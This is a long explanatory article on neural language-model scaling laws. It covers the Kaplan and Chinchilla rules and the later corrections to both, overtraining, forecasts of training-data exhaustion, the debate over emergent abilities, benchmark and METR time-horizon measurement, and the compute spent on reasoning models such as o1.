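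"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not all hold at every scale. Under its rule for dividing compute between model size and data, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimated that the two laws would conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. It described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI released four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

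### How DeepMind tested the balance

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time each. Then they found which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley for each budget, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest see too little text. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
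3. They fitted a single formula to all the results, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which Ho and colleagues later extended to measure algorithmic progress. For a fixed budget of 6*ND*, the loss is lowest when *N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three methods imply that developers with ten times as much compute should use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. The first method gives about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 205 billion for one with 10 billion. These estimates are the source of the rule of thumb that developers should use 20 tokens per parameter, compared with the 1.7 used for GPT-3.

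The team then compared the two rules at a budget of 10^21 FLOP, for which the 2020 rule recommended 4.7 billion parameters and the new one 2.9 billion. They trained one model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

Chinchilla and the four times larger Gopher repeated the comparison with almost 600 times as much compute.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
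| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, recalling facts after five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also beat Megatron-Turing on nearly every test they shared, although Megatron-Turing had more than seven times as many parameters and used about 50% more compute.

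The comparison with Gopher varied more than the balance between parameters and data. DeepMind also changed the procedure that adjusts the parameters and stored them more precisely, and these changes alone lowered the loss in a smaller experiment. Four times as much training text was also more likely to include test questions, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought this was less of a concern. The experiment at 10^21 FLOP used the same procedure for both models and favoured the same rule, so the balance between parameters and data very likely explains much of the difference.

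### A hundred times GPT-3's compute

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A developer in 2020 planning a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have needed about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 later used.

Under the 2020 rule, a 100-fold increase in compute multiplies parameters by 100^0.73, or 29, and tokens by 100^0.27, or 3.5. This gives a model with about 5 trillion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens.

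Under the 2022 rule, the number of tokens is 20*N*, so the budget is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². Setting this equal to 3.15 × 10^25 gives about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

The two plans need the same compute to train but differ tenfold in both size and data. The exponents account for only part of this difference. GPT-3 was already too large for its data, and scaling it up at the correct rate would have preserved that imbalance. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data would have produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, still far too large for its data.

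### What went wrong in 2020

DeepMind's researchers suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but the 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it accounted for little of the difference.

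Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters in 2020. A language model's embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts because the trends then looked cleaner. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in one with 20 million parameters the table makes up about half of the total. As models grow, the uncounted share shrinks, so the counted size rises proportionally faster than the true size.

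Pearce and Song tested how much leaving out the embedding mattered by using DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters. Without the embedding, the best model size seemed to grow with training compute C as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on the version of the formula, close to the exponent of 0.73 in the 2020 paper. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

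In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment and then corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, on models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The exponents below are for one of their two text datasets, and the other gave similar values.

| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Growth of the best model size |
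|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 experiment | C^0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | C^0.60 |
| Matching the fall in learning rate to each run | C^0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model, with no fall in the rate | C^0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 percent for the largest of these models and about 90 percent for the smallest.

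The 2020 experiments gave every model the same warm-up, the opening stretch of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire optimal run for some of the smallest models. Those models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up, which made them seem to need more data than they did. The optimal amount of data therefore seemed to grow slowly as compute increased.

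Kaplan and colleagues also used the same batch size throughout. The batch size is the amount of text the program processes before each adjustment, and theirs was so large that small models received only a few hundred adjustments. They noticed this problem and tried to correct for it mathematically, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the 0.73 they recommended. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72 when they tuned the batch size but kept the other two errors.

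Pearce and Song get close to 0.73 from uncounted parameters alone, while Porian and colleagues think the warm-up also mattered. The account from Porian and colleagues is probably more complete, because it rests on much larger experiments and also explains the original 0.88. Both groups agree that the distortions are severe only in small models. The largest model in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI applied the results to one with 175 billion.

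### A mistake in the 2022 paper

The DeepMind paper also had an error. Its third method implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, but the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the position and colour of each point in one of the paper's charts. When they fitted the formula again, they got:

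L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

With these values, the best size grows as C^0.51 and the best ratio is again about 20. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. The paper had also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 percent at typical amounts of data. The narrow range DeepMind gave for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

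The correction strengthened the paper's main conclusion, because all three methods now agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice after testing how much the results depend on details of the analysis. The ratio of 20 is only approximate. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, found that better data favours somewhat larger models and fewer tokens.

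Researchers agree less about how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The 2020 compute law doesn't separate out the loss that no model can remove, so its exponent describes the whole loss. The corrected DeepMind formula implies that ten times more compute removes about 34 percent of the avoidable loss. Porian and colleagues' results imply about 21 percent, and those of Gundlach and colleagues about 19 percent. The studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, which may explain the gap. A developer can therefore rely more on the balance between size and data than on any general figure for the gain from ten times more compute.

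### What the error cost

Ho and colleagues estimated that the 2020 rule took 1.75 times as much compute as the 2022 rule to reach the same performance at the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 1.9 doublings for a typical notable model of 2023 is equivalent to 3.7 times as much compute, and they put the difference at less than tenfold across much of the range that developers use.

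These estimates compare one rule with another, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. For the models that companies built, the corrected formula also gives an estimate of how much compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, compared with a balanced model |
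|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2× |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3× |
| PaLM | 540 billion | about 780 billion | 1.4 | 1.7× |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 100 times GPT-3's compute, 2020 rule | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.2 | 5× |

PaLM does much better in this estimate than in the one by Ho and colleagues, partly because Google trained it on more data than the 2020 rule called for. Following the rule wasted compute, but the loss was modest compared with the growth in training compute. At fivefold growth a year, a developer can make up for a twofold loss in about five months. If developers had kept following the rule, the waste would have grown with each larger model.

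### Why developers now go far beyond 20 tokens

The 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Smaller models therefore cost less to run, so a company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the rule specifies. Researchers call this overtraining.

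According to the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would reach the same loss as Chinchilla after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute, but each answer would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 125 billion tokens. At that rate, the smaller model would make up for its extra training compute in about three weeks.

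Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 10 times as many tokens per parameter as the 2022 rule recommends for the version with 70 billion parameters, and nearly 100 times as many for the version with 8 billion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* models a developer's revenues and costs, and finds that overtraining by as much as 100 times could maximise profit, depending on how much demand rises with quality. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less, because the extra training is so expensive.

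This practice does not show that the 2022 rule was wrong. Developers still need the rule to work out how much performance they give up by choosing a smaller model. But a forecaster who assumed that companies would follow it would have overestimated the models' parameter counts and underestimated their training data, the same kind of mistake as in 2020, though for a different reason.

### Parameter counts stop measuring progress

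Before Chinchilla, people often compared language models by parameter count. This was reasonable under the 2020 rule, because a developer who followed it would increase parameters almost as fast as compute. CSET's 2022 estimate for GPT-4, for example, started from a guess that it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

Chinchilla outperformed a model with four times as many parameters. Overtraining, which means training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size, has since further weakened the link between parameter count and training compute. The smallest Llama 3 model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so they can have very many parameters and need relatively little compute. Google's Switch Transformer, a 2021 model of this kind, had 1.7 trillion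 parameters.

Training compute is a better single measure than parameter count because it reflects both model size and the amount of data. A forecaster who knows only the parameter count cannot tell whether a small model is a cheap experiment or the product of a very long training run.

### Would developers run out of text?

Under the 2022 rule, data could also limit progress. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the 2020 rule requires only 12 times as much text, but the 2022 rule requires 100 times as much.

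Seven months after the Chinchilla paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when developers would have used all the available text. They counted books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages as high-quality text. They estimated that 4.6 to 17 trillion words of it existed, with a central estimate of 9 trillion, and that this stock was growing by 4 or 5 percent a year. The largest training sets contained about 2 trillion words and had been doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a training set would reach 9 trillion words in the summer of 2025. They concluded that developers would run out of high-quality text between 2023 and 2027, probably before 2026, and run out of lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

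Training sets grew even faster than this. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the central estimate for the entire stock of high-quality text. But the predicted shortage did not follow, because the estimate was much too low.

Epoch AI revised its forecast in 2024 for two reasons. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of training text about fivefold. They had also found that developers can train a model on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the effective stock by another two to five times. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI predicted that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

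Villalobos and colleagues had acknowledged that better ways of extracting good text from poor sources, artificial data, and more efficient methods could prove them wrong. These were good caveats, but the range of dates did not allow for them. "Almost surely" before 2027 was too confident because the forecast depended on how developers defined good text in 2022.

The revised forecast looks plausible so far, though companies rarely disclose how much text they use. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP on pre-training at the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, or 14 percent of the revised stock of 300 trillion. Overtraining by a factor of five would raise this to about 90 trillion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text needed grows about 2.2-fold, so a balanced model would use up the stock in early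 2028 and an overtrained one about a year earlier. If the largest runs have stopped growing since Grok 4, this will happen later. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would require at most about 18 trillion tokens at the balanced ratio.

Progress would continue for a while after developers had used all the public text. They could train on text written by models, although in 2024 Epoch AI thought this worked reliably only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They could also make models larger without adding text, much as the 2020 rule advised. Epoch AI estimates that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before levelling off.

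## Did the scaling laws predict what models could do?

The scaling laws only partly predicted what models could do. Loss kept falling along a smooth curve at least as far as GPT-4, and OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from training runs thousands of times smaller. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody could reliably use a forecast of loss to forecast particular abilities. When professional forecasters predicted future test scores in 2021, they greatly underestimated progress in language and mathematics, in one case by a factor of four.

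### GPT-4's loss

The best documented test of loss prediction on a very large model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company's researchers fitted a curve to the results of smaller models that they had trained in the same way. These models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no model can remove. The researchers measured loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely.

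OpenAI fitted this curve to its own models. A published formula would have been much less precise. Published estimates of how quickly loss falls differ so much that, after a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the corrected DeepMind formula predicts only half as much avoidable loss as the results of Porian and colleagues do. The general shape of the scaling laws held, but an accurate forecast required a set of small models built like the large one, and outsiders did not have those.

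Evidence from larger models is limited because the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 leave out compute. OpenAI's published test goes only as far as GPT-4, which used about a twenty-fourth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the researchers fitted

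−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and *k* are positive constants. The logarithm makes faint progress visible. An improvement from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as an improvement from one in ten to success every time.

The researchers registered their predictions before training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to show in its chart, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

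This was a success, but the method only works for abilities that small models already have to a slight degree. The researchers restricted the fit to problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. They could not forecast success on problems that the small models never solved.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI did not report predicting that result in advance.

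### The warning from 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this gap between loss and abilities a year before GPT-4 came out. The paper came from Anthropic and was written partly for policymakers. Its authors included Danny Hernandez, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, who had produced or promoted several of the earlier measurements.

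"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) argued that a model's overall loss can fall smoothly while its performance on a specific task jumps, because loss is an average over many kinds of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. The paper compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

They gave three examples:

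- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters managed 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion managed 80 percent.
- On the MMLU exam questions, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, where guessing gives 25. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60.
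- A Google model that writes programs solved 6 percent of a set of problems with 68 billion parameters and 13 percent with 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out another difficulty that scaling curves could not solve. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developer may not know that it has an ability until someone asks for it. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs.

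The paper also argued that the scaling laws made companies more likely to build models whose abilities nobody had foreseen. A company that knows that more compute will lower the loss can invest in a larger model with less risk, even if it can't predict what the model will be able to do.

### Are the jumps real?

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples, mostly tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size.

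GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10^23. Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a fixed amount of compute, and they warned that better training data might lower these thresholds.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, also failed. PaLM then succeeded with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and no major change of design. Even GPT-3's own developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a possible design flaw.

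Some techniques also appeared useless on small models but worked on larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems only when the model had been trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if all *n* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, accuracy is p^n. The errors are not independent, but the approximation matches the published jumps fairly well.

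| Chance of getting each token right | Five-token answer fully right | Ten-token answer fully right | Average number of wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

The last column improves steadily, while accuracy on ten-token answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make the jump look more abrupt, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will usually score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

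The three researchers tested this explanation in several ways. When they gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, the large collection of tasks from which many of the reported jumps came, they found that two of the 39 preferred measures, both strict, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

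Their account fits GPT-3's addition results quite well. If every answer had four digits and each digit were a separate token, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent would mean the models got about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right, which is a fast improvement but not a sudden leap.

The reply convincingly explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to prepare for them. An accountant has no use for a sum with three correct digits out of four, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. In such cases the strict measure matters, and on that measure the ability does arrive suddenly. Scientists interviewed by Quanta Magazine also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

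Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They found that loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks fell even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss when accuracy would begin to rise.

In principle, the mathematics in the reply offers a way to do so. The loss on each token is −log *p*, so for an answer of *n* tokens, −log(accuracy) equals *n* times the loss. If the loss falls along a power law, so does −log(accuracy), which is the same kind of curve that OpenAI fitted for HumanEval. A forecaster with enough results from small models could extend the curve and predict the jump, but would need access to the models and would have to know in advance which task to measure.

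Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and others explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent. If it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong answers, each gets about 23 percent and the model chooses correctly. If one wrong answer gets 40 percent, the model chooses that answer instead, even though its loss on the right answer is the same.

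The dispute over emergent abilities is unresolved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers later findings of jumps that persist even under continuous measures. But across about 100 public models, several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves that researchers can fit using only the weaker models. Much of what looked unpredictable in 2022 was therefore predictable with better data, though probably not all of it.

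### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first predictions with the results. The two tests of language models were MMLU and MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems.

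| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought both results very unlikely. Their forecasts for the other two tests were more accurate. Progress on recognising actions in video was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on classifying deliberately distorted images was somewhat slower.

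The MATH result of 50.3 percent came out on the day the forecast closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters look much better. They still underestimated the pace of progress, because they had expected scores to pass 50 percent only by 2025. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of its prediction for 2026.

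Extrapolating from model size would have given an even lower number. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and said that if this continued, progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. This was partly right. The record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working and took the most common answer from many attempts. But these methods arrived within about a year, and they were used on a much larger model than any tested in the paper.

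The next round of forecasts went better for people who thought about where the gains would come from. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add by June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score, GPT-4's 86.4 percent, was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The professional forecasters were right about MATH this time, but their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, about 14 points too low.

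Steinhardt's breakdown suggests that forecasters could make reasonable predictions a year ahead by combining scaling trends with expectations about new techniques. But two questions are not much evidence, and the breakdown left out the effect of training on more data.

### Predicting scores from compute

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested more systematically how well training compute can predict scores. Owen took models of eleven designs, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute, and used the smaller ones to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were wrong by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks.

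This is close to what Ganguli and colleagues said about seasons and days. An error of 6 points is small enough for a useful forecast of general progress, but 18 points can be the difference between a model that is nearly useless at a task and one that is fairly good at it. The test also covered only a tenfold increase in compute, whereas GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Forecasts based on compute alone miss differences in how well developers use it, such as those behind Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher.

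Developers can make better predictions about their own models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the usual power laws for loss could not accurately predict task performance. They instead used a model's size and training data to predict its loss on a task's answers, then used that loss to predict its accuracy. With small models that took about 1 percent of the compute of the large ones, they predicted the large models' accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. On four others, the average error was about 7 points.

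### Measuring abilities directly

Because loss is a poor guide to abilities, researchers have built measures of ability that they can follow over many years. Epoch AI finds that most individual tests become too easy within one to three years. By 2025, OpenAI's models had reached 93 percent on MMLU and 99 percent on HumanEval, so neither test could measure much further progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The version that Epoch AI described in June 2026 used 41. Each model gets an ability *A*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The expected score is then roughly

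score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

Claude Fable 5.2 set an Index record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. These numbers mean little on their own, because adding the same amount to every *A* and *D* would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore also converts Index values back into expected scores on particular tests. The Index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, but it measures only what its tests cover and will overstate progress if developers tune their models for those tests.

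The other main measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

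GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This does not mean that it could work alone for that long, or that it could do half of everything people do in that time. Among tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project would often need less time.

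*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added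 longer tasks partly to fix this.

Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

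Even a good measure of output is hard to extrapolate with confidence. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. In March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, but it used a harder set of tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

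The most serious limit is that a program can check the answers to most of the tasks. METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

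*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because they depend on converting one measure into another and the companies' tasks are different. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, so the direction of the gap is probably right.

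### What the loss curves could tell a policymaker in 2022

Neither of these measures existed in 2022. A policymaker who had only the loss curves could have inferred that models would keep getting better at predicting text as they grew, and that companies therefore had good reason to build larger ones. The policymaker could also reasonably have expected higher average scores across a wide range of tests. The curves gave almost no information about which abilities would appear, or when.

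The corrected DeepMind formula predicts a loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and about 1.90 for a model with GPT-4's compute and a good balance between model size and training data. This 5 percent fall means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 13 to 15 percent. Nobody could have worked out from this that a model would pass the bar exam. The same formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 1 percent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

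Ganguli and colleagues warned in February 2022 that a model's abilities could change abruptly even when scaling curves were smooth. Each new model therefore had to be tested for the abilities that mattered, including ones that earlier models had shown no sign of. A government that wanted any warning before a model existed would have needed task results from the developer's smaller models, which only the developer had. In 2023, OpenAI said that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

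## What did the measurements miss about compute spent after pre-training?

The measurements of 2018 to 2022 covered the compute used to train a model, and for language models nearly all of that was pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by using compute to train models to reason through reinforcement learning and to let them reason for longer before answering. At first, neither added much to the totals researchers tracked. Benchmark scores therefore rose faster while the training compute of the best models grew slowly, and the most capable model was often not the one with the most training compute.

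### What o1 changed

OpenAI made both methods public on 12 September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning of this kind starts after pre-training. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition mathematics question, and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It makes many attempts at many problems, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that chains like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

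After training, the developer can spend more compute on each question by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or by collecting many answers and choosing one. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for thinking. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but each equal gain required multiplying the compute. Using values read from the charts, Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) reports that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

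OpenAI's results for the 2024 exam show how the two methods work together:

| Model | One answer per problem | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 9% | 13% |
| o1-preview, an early version | 45% | 57% |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |

OpenAI gives 12 percent for GPT-4o elsewhere in the same post, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Using 64 times as much inference compute raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, so extra attempts could not replace the training. o1 reached 93 percent when a separate scoring program picked the best of 1,000 answers per problem.

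A version of o1 with further training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the human contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when OpenAI chose the submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

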